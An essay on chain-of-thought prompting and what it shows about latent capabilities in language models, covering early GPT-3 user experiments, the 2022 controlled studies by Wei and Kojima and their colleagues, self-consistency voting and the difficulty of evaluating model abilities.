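# Chain-of-thought prompting and what it shows about latent capability in language models

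## What step-by-step prompting is, and three meanings of latent capability

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. The name comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few worked solutions in the prompt, and the model then produced worked solutions of its own. A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the worked solutions with a single sentence, "Let's think step by step". Both groups reported large gains in accuracy on arithmetic word problems without changing the model.

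Kojima and colleagues took their result as a hint of "untapped and understudied" abilities inside the models. Such an ability is usually called a latent capability, meaning one that a model's ordinary output does not show but that another way of using the model, or a little extra training, brings out. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, whether by prompts, sampling, tools or light training. This matters in practice because developers and regulators rely on tests of what a model can do. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Elicitation Game* that people have in numerous cases drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

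### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its network takes in a list of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a standard formula (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next. One run of the network is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. To write anything longer, the software around the network starts with some text, chooses the next token from the probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop for students.

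The prompt is the text the user supplies at the start. On each pass, the model's input is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. Chain of thought depends on this, because once the model has written down an intermediate result, it can use that result from the text on later passes instead of recomputing it inside the network.

The loop can choose each token in different ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually with a "temperature" setting that controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. Suppose that after the words "The answer is" a network gives 27 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding prints 27 every time, while sampling prints 9 in about four runs out of ten. A wrong answer under greedy decoding therefore shows only which token was most probable,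 not how close the right one came. Researchers who want to capture this difference use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues both used greedy decoding for their main experiments.

Whether the loop counts as part of the model affects what it means to say that "the model" can do something. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify the model with the core function alone, which takes in tokens and outputs scores. The decoding rule and the prompt then count as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone inspects a vase. They admit that this is largely a convention, but it fits how researchers talk about prompting, as the use of a single model under different conditions.

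Models also differ in their training. A base model has been trained only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests. Kojima and colleagues tested both kinds, including the original GPT-3 (base) and OpenAI's InstructGPT series (instruction-tuned). A reasoning model has been trained, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards some outputs over others), to write a long chain of thought before it answers, so it needs no special prompt to produce steps. When people say that chain-of-thought prompting worked "with no change to the model", they mean no change at the moment of prompting, though an instruction-tuned model has already had a good deal of training to make it useful to its users.

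### One problem, four prompts

Wei and colleagues illustrate their method with this word problem: A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now? A prompt can present this problem in four formats. Few-shot prompts include solved examples, while zero-shot prompts include none. Either kind can be written to elicit the answer immediately (direct answering) or a chain of thought first.

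| Format | What comes before the apples problem | What comes after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few-shot | A solved problem: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The solution reads only "The answer is 11." | Nothing; the model continues in the style of the example |
| Few-shot with chain of thought | The tennis-ball problem again, with its working written out (two cans make 6 balls, 5 + 6 = 11) before the answer | Nothing; the model continues in the style of the example |
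| Zero-shot | Nothing | A phrase such as "The answer is" |
| Zero-shot with trigger phrase | Nothing | "Let's think step by step." |

When the few-shot prompt gave only the answer to the tennis-ball problem, the model answered 27, which no adding or subtracting of 23, 20 and 6 will give. When the prompt also included the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The two prompts were otherwise identical. The figure shows one example to save space, but for most of their arithmetic tests Wei and colleagues used eight, with chains of thought they wrote by hand. The figure does not name the model, and Wei and colleagues reported no zero-shot tests, so these results compare only the two few-shot prompts.

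Using the trigger phrase takes more steps than the table shows. In Kojima and colleagues' procedure, the model first writes out its reasoning after the phrase "Let's think step by step". The experimenters then feed the question and the reasoning back in, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model completes it. Few-shot prompts can skip this second stage because their examples already show the model how an answer should end. A small program then extracts the answer from the text using a rule, and every accuracy figure in this literature depends on some rule of this kind. For example, if the model writes "probably 375 and 376", the program takes 375.

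The fourth format is useful because worked examples leave open where the method came from. The tennis-ball solution shows the model how to split a word problem into small sums, so the model could have picked up the procedure from the prompt. "Let's think step by step" contains nothing about apples, subtraction or the order of operations, so any sensible procedure that follows it must have come from the model.

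One correct answer to the apples problem proves very little. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random, which would eventually print 9 too. They also describe a prompt that tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model prints 57, which is correct but doesn't show whether it can add. They suggest changing the input and seeing how the output responds. In the cafeteria problem, changing 23 apples to 24 should change the answer to 10, while calling the cafeteria a canteen should leave it at 9.

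Researchers therefore test models on large collections of problems, and two come up repeatedly. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021, consists of school-level math word problems that take several steps. MultiArith, from Roy and Roth (2015), consists of arithmetic word problems that need more than one operation. In their Google research blog post *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, Wei and Zhou (2022) describe both as collections of problems much like the apples one.

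### Three things "latent" can mean

Suppose that a model reliably fails problems of this sort under one prompt and reliably solves them under another. It is natural to say that the capability was there all along. But that sentence can mean at least three things, and they make different predictions:

1. A one-pass skill: the model can produce the answer directly, in one forward pass (or one for each token of the answer), and the first prompt hid this.
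2. A written-step skill: the unchanged model can reach the answer, but only by writing steps and using what it has written.
3. A light-training skill: the model can reach the answer only after a small amount of further training.

On the one-pass reading, the failure is a fault of the test. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but gets them wrong in a badly lit room. His competence is intact and only his performance suffers. This also happens with language models. Safety training makes a model much less likely to produce hate speech, but certain prompts bring it back, so Harding and Sharadin think the training left the ability in place and changed only how often the model uses it.

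To support the claim that a model can do arithmetic in one pass, an experimenter has to forbid written steps and vary everything else, such as the examples and the wording. If some prompt then gets reliable direct answers, the skill did not depend on writing. The essay *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a test of this type, in which a model must answer a mathematics question immediately. One version puts filler tokens before the answer, which are irrelevant text such as a count up from one. Filler is hard to classify because it gives the network more room to compute than the bare question does, but it records no intermediate results. Since any reasoning still has to happen inside the network, it seems better to count success with filler as one-pass. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* relies on a similar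 contrast between reasoning in a single forward pass and reasoning that the model writes out.

On the written-step reading, a model can do a task only if it writes out steps. One good experiment can show that the model succeeds with steps. Showing that it cannot succeed without them is much harder, because that means ruling out every direct prompt, including those nobody has tried. Repeated failures with direct prompts make the claim plausible, and a mathematical argument that a network of a given design cannot do the task in one pass would make it much stronger.

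We can also test whether the model uses the steps it writes. One way is to change "23 − 20 = 3" to "23 − 20 = 5" in the chain of thought from the apples problem and let the model continue. If it uses the text, the final answer should change from 9 to 11. If it still prints 9, either the answer was already available inside the network or the model recomputed it from the question. In both cases, the written step mattered less than it appeared to.

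Harding and Sharadin lean towards the written-step reading, though they do not put it in those terms. On their account, a model has a capability if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries", and it tries a task if aiming at that task is the best explanation of its output. They suggest that few-shot examples get a model to try the intended task instead of another one, while a chain of thought raises the chance of success at a task the model is already trying. The distinction is useful, but they offer it as an interpretation and do not test it. It is also unclear whether the trigger phrase only raises the chance of success. A base model given a bare question might continue with another question, and the phrase could help simply by making a solution the likely continuation.

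A skill that a model shows only when it writes out steps is arguably not latent, since a person who can do long multiplication only on paper can still do long multiplication. Harding and Sharadin's account supports this view because it treats writing steps as just another background condition. The skill is hidden only in the sense that someone who has asked only for immediate answers would not know it exists.

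Researchers disagree about whether a skill that appears after light training counts as latent. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (changing the model's internal activations while it runs) can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. By that definition, a skill that requires light training is not latent. Harding and Sharadin hold that training, strictly speaking, creates a new model, but that success after very little training is indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability. The broader usage, which counts such skills as latent, seems more helpful, provided that someone can specify how much training counts as light.

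Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a measure. They start from the difficulty that a latent capability and a missing one can look identical before training, and that both can improve with more data. Their proposal is to count how much usable information the model takes from the training examples. Show the model the examples one at a time. Before each update, record the cost of the correct answer in bits, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it: a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a surprise costs a lot. Add up the costs, then subtract what the finished model would pay on the same number of fresh examples:

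$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n \, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here ℓ is the loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ for the model just before it trains on that example (θᵢ₋₁), and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on examples outside the training set. Suppose there are 100 training examples and the finished model's average test loss is 1 bit per answer. If the loss is 6 bits on the first training answer and 1 bit on each of the other 99, the total is 105 bits and the excess is 5. If the loss falls steadily from 6 bits to 1 over the whole run, the total is 350 bits and the excess is 250. Both runs start and finish at the same level of skill, but the model in the first run seems to have needed only to learn what the experimenter wanted.

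Donoway and colleagues give an example of how that could happen. Both "4" and "a simple addition problem" are correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?", so a model that can add may still need one labelled example to learn which response the task calls for. Part of any early improvement may therefore come from the model learning the form of an answer, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. The measure also depends on the training algorithm, so it does not provide a universal line between bringing out a skill and teaching one.

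The evidence for a light-training skill is a large improvement from very little information on a task where prompting alone had failed. *Bits That Count* applies this measure to trained models. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead measures how few parameters training must adjust to close most of the gap between the original model and a fully retrained one. Donoway and colleagues note that the distinction matters for safety, because people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent skill, whereas teaching a missing one takes more information, and the amount is more predictable.

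Prompting does not change the model's parameters, so a skill that a prompt brings out cannot be one that appears only after training. That meaning of latent capability matters for reasoning models, where a base model is trained further before it produces long chains of thought. For the prompting results of 2022, the two remaining meanings are a skill the model can use in one pass and a skill that requires written steps. The cafeteria example fits both, because the network may have been able to compute 9 directly with a better prompt, or it may have needed to write the 3 before it could add the 6. Which meaning does the success of step-by-step prompting support, and does the answer vary by task?

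## What early GPT-3 users noticed

The first evidence on this came from people playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. The game's "Dragon" mode ran on a version of GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in May 2020. Other people could try GPT-3 through a test version of OpenAI's programming interface (API). The GPT-3 paper reported that the model got most multiplication problems wrong when it had to answer directly.

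In July 2020 users of both found a way around the arithmetic failures. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who experimented heavily with GPT-3 that summer, writes in *NN Inner Monologue* that the model usually failed if a player simply asked for the answer, but the player could often coax it to a solution by setting up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem step by step. The early examples in Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* include two tweets of 17 July by a user called kleptid and threads from the anonymous forum 4chan, in which players talked to Holo, a wolf-girl from an anime series, and to Lilly, from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. According to Gwern's *GPT 3*, some players went further and asked Holo to guess an answer and check it, or to try every possibility.

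The players' part in this became more widely known only in April 2026, when The Atlantic published an article about it by Reisner. Lara Translate's summary, also titled *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, presents the article as sceptical, arguing that the model imitates the many worked solutions in its training text and that the steps help because they add context. That may well be right, but it leaves open whether GPT-3 had a hidden skill. If imitating worked solutions reliably produces correct answers to new sums, the model can do the sums, whatever the process is called.

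### Why the steps might have helped

Gwern's explanation is that GPT-3 can only solve problems that fit into one forward pass, and some problems involve too many steps that depend on one another, even if the model could manage each step separately. Written steps act as a working memory. Gwern speculates that GPT-3 guesses an answer straight away by default because people rarely show their working in the kind of text it was trained to imitate.

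On this account, GPT-3 can't multiply in one pass, and it doesn't write out the working unless the prompt makes working likely. The first claim is the written-step reading, and the second would explain why the skill stayed hidden. Gwern offers the second only as speculation, and the players' dialogues don't test either claim.

Tokenization was a rival explanation for at least some of the arithmetic failures. GPT-3 receives numbers as tokens that may contain one digit or several, so a long number doesn't reach it as a row of single digits. Gwern reports that arithmetic "improves enormously" when the numbers contain commas. Because a comma records no intermediate result, this improvement suggests that GPT-3 could do some arithmetic in one pass, but the format of the question had obscured the skill. The Holo dialogues suggest instead that the model needed written steps. Both explanations could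 be true, with each accounting for part of the failure.

### An experiment with lists

Most of the early examples were screenshots and short posts. *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (Robertson, 2020) describes one attempt in more detail. The aim was to get GPT-3 to sum a list of numbers recursively, by adding the first number to the sum of the rest.

Robertson first asked the model how to split the task into two steps. It explained the first step wrongly, then corrected itself after more prompting. Robertson then ran two separate conversations with GPT-3, one that returned the first item of the list and one that kept a running total. The full run needed two "re-rolls", where the user discards a response and draws another, because the model failed to give an answer. The model could do simple additions by this stage but struggled with large ones.

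This is more informative than a screenshot of a correct answer, because Robertson says when the re-rolls happened and leaves the mistakes in. It also shows how much Robertson contributed by choosing to use two conversations, designing the prompts for each and noticing when an explanation was wrong. One commenter under the post worried that people will tend to share the examples where it is hardest to see how much work the human is doing. Someone who was apparently Robertson replied, agreeing that finding the right prompts "was not trivial" and admitting that they had nearly given up several times.

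### Presence and absence

On 17 July 2020, the same day as kleptid's tweets, Gwern (2020) reminded other users that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." His reason was that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, he had eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

A single prompt that reliably works shows that GPT-3 can do a task, but showing that it can't would require ruling out every prompt. GPT-3's vocabulary has roughly 51,000 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Most are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too numerous to test.

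Gwern compares testing a language model to giving a child an IQ test. A child is very unlikely to get a high score by accident, but can get a low one because of fear, boredom or poor English, or on purpose. A language model can also fail for many reasons, and Gwern lists four to rule out first: too little room for the text, a bad prompt, tokens that hide the relevant detail, and random sampling that produces a poor continuation.

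Two of his examples don't involve written steps. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored below chance in OpenAI's paper, and better prompts raised the score to over 70%. The other example comes from Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), which found that OpenAI's ten-example prompt for translating French into English did worse than a bare "French:" and "English:" format with no examples. The model apparently treated the ten examples as a story to continue, so adding examples to a prompt can also hide a skill.

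The first half of the maxim has limits too, since a model can get a right answer by luck or from the prompt. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s, illustrates both problems. A model that guesses will be right half the time, so Gwern looked at the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two answers. They stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many solved examples he added. This is much better evidence that the ability was absent than wrong answers would be, because it rules out the possibility that the right answer had the higher probability but sampling picked the wrong one.

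Gwern's bibliography lists a tweet from someone who had seen AI Dungeon players discuss mathematics in simple language and tried the same approach on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. The user reported "decent results" only after telling GPT-3 to count the 1s, and the model was still somewhat confused. Another user invented a notation for working through the digits in pairs, and GPT-3 almost got the answer right. Because both users supplied the method, these attempts suggest that GPT-3 could partly follow a procedure for parity, but they don't show whether it could devise one.

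Taken too literally, the maxim would also make it impossible to argue that a model lacks a given ability, since a believer could always ask for one more prompt. Gwern does consider explanations such as "language models will never solve X", but only after ruling out the ordinary causes of failure.

### From forum posts to papers

Researchers then rediscovered the idea several times. In 2021, besides their work on translation, Reynolds and McDonell used the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". Like the trigger phrase Kojima and colleagues used the following year, it asks for steps without demonstrating any. Reynolds and McDonell didn't measure how much it helped, so their readers couldn't tell whether it was worth using.

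In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye and colleagues studied written steps more systematically by training models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. They showed that written steps help a model that has learned to produce them. The AI Dungeon players had raised a different question, whether GPT-3 could already use such steps when it was released. The scratchpad result leaves that open, because the training may have taught the models the procedure.

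Wei and colleagues measured the effect of prompting alone in January 2022. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and theirs, and writes that people discovered a year and a half late that a publicly released model was much more capable than they had thought. Matuschak concludes that it may not be possible to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before release, and refers readers to Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) on this point.

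I would split the delay in two.

Users noticed the effect within about two months of GPT-3's announcement, but nobody published a controlled measurement of it for another year and a half. The first delay supports Matuschak's worry, because OpenAI had tested arithmetic before release and its direct questions missed what players soon found. The second delay has more to do with a lack of attention, since the technique needed no new equipment or training and people had described it in public. Even so, an evaluator who relied on published benchmark results in 2021 would have underrated the model.

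### What the anecdotes leave open

The researchers who waited for better evidence had some good reasons, because AI Dungeon was a strange place to test GPT-3. On 2 August 2020 Nick Walton of AI Dungeon, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), warned that the first response to any custom prompt came from the older and much smaller GPT-2, to stop people using the game to get free access to GPT-3. The company had also trained its version of GPT-3 further on its own dataset and chosen settings to suit the game.

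Some of the failures attributed to GPT-3 may therefore have come from a different model. One commenter on Robertson's post tried to reproduce the results by pasting a question about adding up a list into a new custom game. The reply was muddled and ended by recommending a function called recursive_sum(). Robertson answered that the commenter might have given up too quickly after the first response. If Walton's block was already in place, that response didn't come from GPT-3. The critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis also used AI Dungeon to look for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong. Gwern recounts that when Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them.

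The successes are also hard to interpret, because players could re-roll bad responses and share only the good ones. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a player who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing at least one correct solution (1 − 0.9²⁰). A screenshot of that solution looks just like one from a model that is right every time. It shows that the model could produce a correct solution, which matters for pass@k, but it provides very little evidence about reliability.

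The posts also lacked a proper baseline. Measuring what the steps added would have required giving the same model the same problems with and without steps, under the same settings, and counting the correct answers. Comparing an AI Dungeon dialogue with the arithmetic scores in OpenAI's paper doesn't isolate the effect of the steps, because the game's model had extra training and different settings as well as a different prompt.

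A player who knows the answer and keeps questioning the character until it appears also helps the model, by showing it which earlier answers were wrong. Even without such hints, bringing in Holo changes several things at once. It adds to the prompt a character known for being clever, a style of text in which people explain themselves, and a request for steps. Any of these might have made a correct answer more likely, and only the last concerns written reasoning.

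## The controlled comparisons of 2022

In January 2022, Wei and colleagues ran the controlled comparison that the AI Dungeon posts lacked. They built two prompts from the same eight solved problems, one showing the working and one giving only the answers, and used both on four collections of math word problems. For a fifth collection, AQuA, which is multiple choice, they used four different examples. They tested models from five families: instruction-tuned GPT-3, Codex (an OpenAI model trained on computer code), and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2.

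The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest model in each family, first with direct answering and then with a chain of thought. SingleOp problems take only one operation, unlike those in MultiArith and GSM8K.

| Model | SingleOp | MultiArith | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 24.9 → 27.2 | 5.0 → 10.7 | 4.1 → 4.4 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 73.2 → 76.2 | 7.6 → 44.9 | 6.5 → 14.3 |
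| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 90.9 → 88.8 | 33.8 → 91.7 | 15.6 → 46.9 |
| Codex | 93.1 → 91.8 | 44.0 → 96.2 | 19.7 → 63.1 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 94.1 → 94.1 | 42.2 → 94.7 | 17.9 → 56.9 |

With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM's score on GSM8K more than tripled, while its score on SingleOp didn't change. PaLM already solved 94% of the SingleOp problems, so it had little room to improve, but that can't be the whole explanation. LaMDA had plenty of room to improve on SingleOp and gained only 3 points there, compared with 37 on MultiArith.

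By a rough calculation from its scores, LaMDA should solve about 56% of MultiArith problems (0.75²) if each problem takes two operations and it gets each operation right about 75% of the time. It solved 45% with chain-of-thought prompting and 8% without it. LaMDA could apparently do the separate operations most of the time but could rarely combine them in a direct answer, as Gwern had suspected of GPT-3 in 2020.

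Wei and colleagues also checked more mundane explanations for the improvement. In preliminary tests, increasing the number of direct examples from eight to sixteen didn't close the gap with chain-of-thought prompting. LaMDA scored between 11.1% and 17.6% on GSM8K with other versions of the worked solutions, including some written by crowd workers, compared with 6.5% when answering directly. Replacing the steps with dots, or asking for them after the answer, removed most of the benefit. Luck doesn't explain much either. When the researchers read 50 of LaMDA's chains that ended in a correct answer, they found sound reasoning in all but one or two.

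"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" concluded that direct prompting provides only a "lower bound" on what a model can do. The results support this modest claim. The paper left open whether the network is really reasoning.

The examples in the prompts make it hard to tell whether the model already had the ability. One test asked for the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". PaLM got 7.6% of these right when it answered directly and nearly all of them when it wrote out steps, but Wei and colleagues say that it only had to repeat the steps shown in the prompt with new names. PaLM did generalize somewhat, solving 63% of four-word names after seeing only two-word examples, but a sceptic could still say that the prompt had taught it a method.

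### One sentence and no examples

Kojima and colleagues answered that objection by removing the examples. They used their two-stage procedure to compare the trigger phrase with zero-shot direct answering on 12 datasets. Most of the comparisons used text-davinci-002, the instruction-tuned GPT-3 model that Wei and colleagues had also tested.

| Dataset | What it tests | Direct (%) | With trigger phrase (%) |
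| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SingleEq | Easy arithmetic | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| AddSub | Easy arithmetic | 72.2 | 69.6 |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| MultiArith | Arithmetic in several steps | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic in several steps | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| AQuA | Algebra, multiple choice | 22.4 | 33.5 |
| Last letters | Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| Coin flip | Tracking a coin through four possible flips | 12.8 | 91.4 |
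| Date Understanding | Working out a date | 49.3 | 67.5 |
| Shuffled Objects | Tracking swaps between three objects | 31.3 | 52.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge, multiple choice | 68.8 | 64.6 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 12.7 | 54.8 |

The direct scores on coin flip and StrategyQA are misleadingly low. Both tasks have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and a simpler answer phrase raised both direct scores to about 54%. Compared with these higher scores, chain-of-thought prompting still shows a gain on coin flip but not on StrategyQA.

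When Kojima and colleagues read the chains behind the fall on CommonsenseQA, they found that many were sensible even though the final answer was wrong. One question asks what is necessary for getting in shape, and the expected answer is "exercise". The model reasoned that a person needs exercise, a good diet and sleep, then chose three of the options at once. Another asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model started with "child's room", which was correct, then reasoned that a child's room is in a house and answered "house". The expected answer to these questions is the most natural association, and longer reasoning gave the model more chances to move away from it.

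The gains elsewhere in the table are better evidence than Wei and colleagues' results that the model already had the skill, because the trigger phrase doesn't tell the model how to solve the problem. The same phrase works unchanged on problems about coins, dates and carrots.

On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 scored 17.7% when answering directly with no examples, 33.8% with eight solved examples without working, 78.7% with the trigger phrase alone, and 93.0% with eight examples that included working. The phrase therefore produced, without any examples, about four-fifths of the improvement from zero-shot direct answering to the best result. The proportion was similar on GSM8K, where the model scored 10.4% with zero-shot direct answering, 40.7% with the phrase, and 48.7% with examples that included working.

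Worked examples can also hurt performance if they come from the wrong task. When Kojima and colleagues tested the model on MultiArith using worked examples from CommonsenseQA, it scored 27.0%, far below its score with the trigger phrase. The researchers suggest that models mostly use examples to pick up the answer format.

Even the 78.7% probably understates what the model could do. One problem it failed involved a restaurant that charges $5 per adult and lets children eat free. The model correctly worked out that seven adults would pay $35, but then added the eight children to get $43. In another failure, the model reached the experimenters' length limit while still setting up some algebra.

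### Taking a vote

Both groups used greedy decoding, so each score depends on one chain per problem. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, tried sampling instead. They drew 40 chains for each problem, ignored everything except the final answers, and took the most common one:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{40} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

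Here aᵢ is the answer at the end of chain i, and the sum counts the chains that ended in a. With the prompts from the original study, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

To see why this works, suppose a model reaches the right answer in 40% of its chains and spreads the other 60% evenly over ten wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets about 6% of the votes, so the right one almost always wins, even if the greedy chain is wrong. Voting doesn't help when most chains make the same mistake. It also did little for the weakest model, UL2, which rose from 4.1% to 7.3%.

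Unlike pass@k, the vote doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so the improvement doesn't come from picking out lucky attempts afterwards. For many problems that PaLM got wrong under greedy decoding, the right answer was the one it reached most often when sampled. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by its chain's length-adjusted probability. This made almost no difference (74.1%), because the model gave good and bad chains similar probabilities.

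Kojima and colleagues combined voting with the trigger phrase. With a single greedy chain, PaLM scored 43.0% on GSM8K after the trigger phrase and 56.9% after eight worked examples. With 40 votes, the scores were 70.1% and 74.4%. The gap shrank from about 14 points to 4, which suggests that the examples mainly made a good chain more likely to come out first. If the examples had taught PaLM how to solve the problems, it should have stayed well behind without them, however many chains it sampled. On MultiArith the gap after voting was larger (89.0% and 99.3%), so the examples probably did supply something PaLM lacked there.

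### Tasks chosen because models had failed

BIG-Bench, a collaborative collection of over 200 language tasks, offered a broader basis for claims about reasoning than arithmetic alone. According to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023), the best models had already beaten the average human rater on 65% of its tasks. Suzgun and colleagues (2022) selected 23 of the remaining tasks and called them BIG-Bench Hard.

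*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the rules Suzgun and colleagues used to select tasks. They dropped tasks that had too few examples, no human scores or no simple way to mark the answers, and then every task on which a model had already beaten the average human rater. The remaining tasks range from Date Understanding to evaluating logical expressions. GPT-3, PaLM and other large models had all failed to beat the average rater on these tasks when asked directly.

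Suzgun and colleagues then gave models worked examples with chains of thought, and the models succeeded at many of the tasks. Their earlier failures had largely been due to the evaluations requiring direct answers, rather than to an inability to do the tasks at all.

Beating an average rater is a modest standard, though. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder replacement for these tasks, also points out that most of the problems need only a few steps of reasoning and that some have shortcuts. In one task, the model must name the shape drawn by a series of commands, and the answer is "triangle" whenever there are three line commands. A model could learn that rule without being able to picture the shape.

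### What the training data might explain

Kojima and colleagues took their results to suggest that the trigger phrase brings out broad cognitive abilities, such as a general capacity for logical reasoning, rather than skills for particular tasks. They acknowledge that their work is seriously limited because the companies had published few details about these models' training data.

The models seem unlikely to have simply memorized the answers, because a memorized answer should also appear when the model answers directly, unless the model had memorized it as the last line of a worked solution. Kojima and colleagues also generated the last-letter and coin-flip questions from random names, so the exact questions can't have been in any model's training data. They give June 2021 as the latest date of the data used in text-davinci-002's additional training, and GSM8K came out that October.

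As with the AI Dungeon results, a model that memorized methods from worked solutions in its training text can still have a latent capability, but learning this way is evidence against a *general* one. If the model had learned separate routines for word problems, dates and coin flips, "Let's think step by step" could trigger whichever routine suited the question. The results would look much the same as if one ability were behind them all, so the phrase's success on many tasks is weak evidence for a single ability.

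Additional training raises a harder problem, and Kojima and colleagues' own comparison of GPT-3 models on MultiArith shows why:

| Model | Zero-shot direct (%) | With trigger phrase (%) | Eight worked examples (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original GPT-3 (base) | 3.3 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 (instruction-tuned) | 8.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 (instruction-tuned) | 17.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

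The phrase helped the base model, but far less than it helped the other two. The examples also mattered more for the base model, which got less than half of its total improvement from the phrase alone. If OpenAI's additional training included many step-by-step answers, then some of the ability that the phrase brought out in text-davinci-002 came from that training. Kojima and colleagues reply that the published description of InstructGPT's data shows no special effort to teach multi-step reasoning. But they also note that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how the 001 and 002 models differed, so the description may not cover the model that produced their main results.

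Wang and colleagues gave two Codex models identical prompts with worked examples. They list both as versions of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, but one scored 14.6% on GSM8K and the other 60.1%. Whatever OpenAI changed between the two models made about as much difference as the chain of thought did for PaLM.

PaLM provides the best evidence that the skill doesn't depend on instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues report that it was pre-trained on 780 billion tokens of web pages, books, Wikipedia, news, source code and social media conversations. The trigger phrase raised its score on MultiArith from 25.5% to 66.1%. The list of sources doesn't show how many worked solutions the model saw, but it saw them during ordinary text prediction.

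According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues (2024) attribute the supposedly new abilities of large models to a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. Learning from examples can't explain why the trigger phrase improved PaLM's performance, because that prompt had no examples. Memory and knowledge of language might explain it, depending on what counts as memory. If memory includes remembering how to solve a kind of problem, then the disagreement is largely about what to call the skill.

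### Flat curves and steep ones

So far the comparisons have held the model fixed and changed the prompt. Wei and colleagues also held the prompt fixed and changed the size of the model. These are their results on GSM8K, with the GPT-3 sizes being their best guess:

| Family | Parameters | Direct (%) | With chain of thought (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 |
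| | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Scores rose slowly with model size when models answered directly, but when models wrote out their steps first, scores started slightly lower and then climbed steeply. The small models wrote fluent chains of reasoning that made no sense, and sometimes never reached an answer.

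The small models saw the same eight worked solutions as the large ones but did not benefit from them, which suggests that the examples did not supply everything needed. The smallest models failed even on the last-letter task, where the prompt contains the whole method. Following a demonstrated method takes some ability, and the large models already had it before they saw the prompt.

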